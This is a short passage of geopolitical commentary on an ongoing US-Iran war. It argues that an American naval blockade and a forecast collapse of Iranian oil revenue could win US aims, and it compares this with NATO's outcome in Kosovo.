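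The war isn't over, and American pressure on Iran no longer depends mainly on bombing. The White House describes the blockade as one of the most successful in history. *Iran War Day 282* (Nicastro, 2026) reported on December 6 that five more tankers had been hit in the strait while diplomats met in Doha, and that CIA director John Ratcliffe expected Iran to exhaust its oil revenues by year's end. If Ratcliffe is right and Iran gives way for lack of money, the United States could still get much of what it wanted without finding the missing launchers, as NATO won in Kosovo while most of the Serbian tanks still worked.
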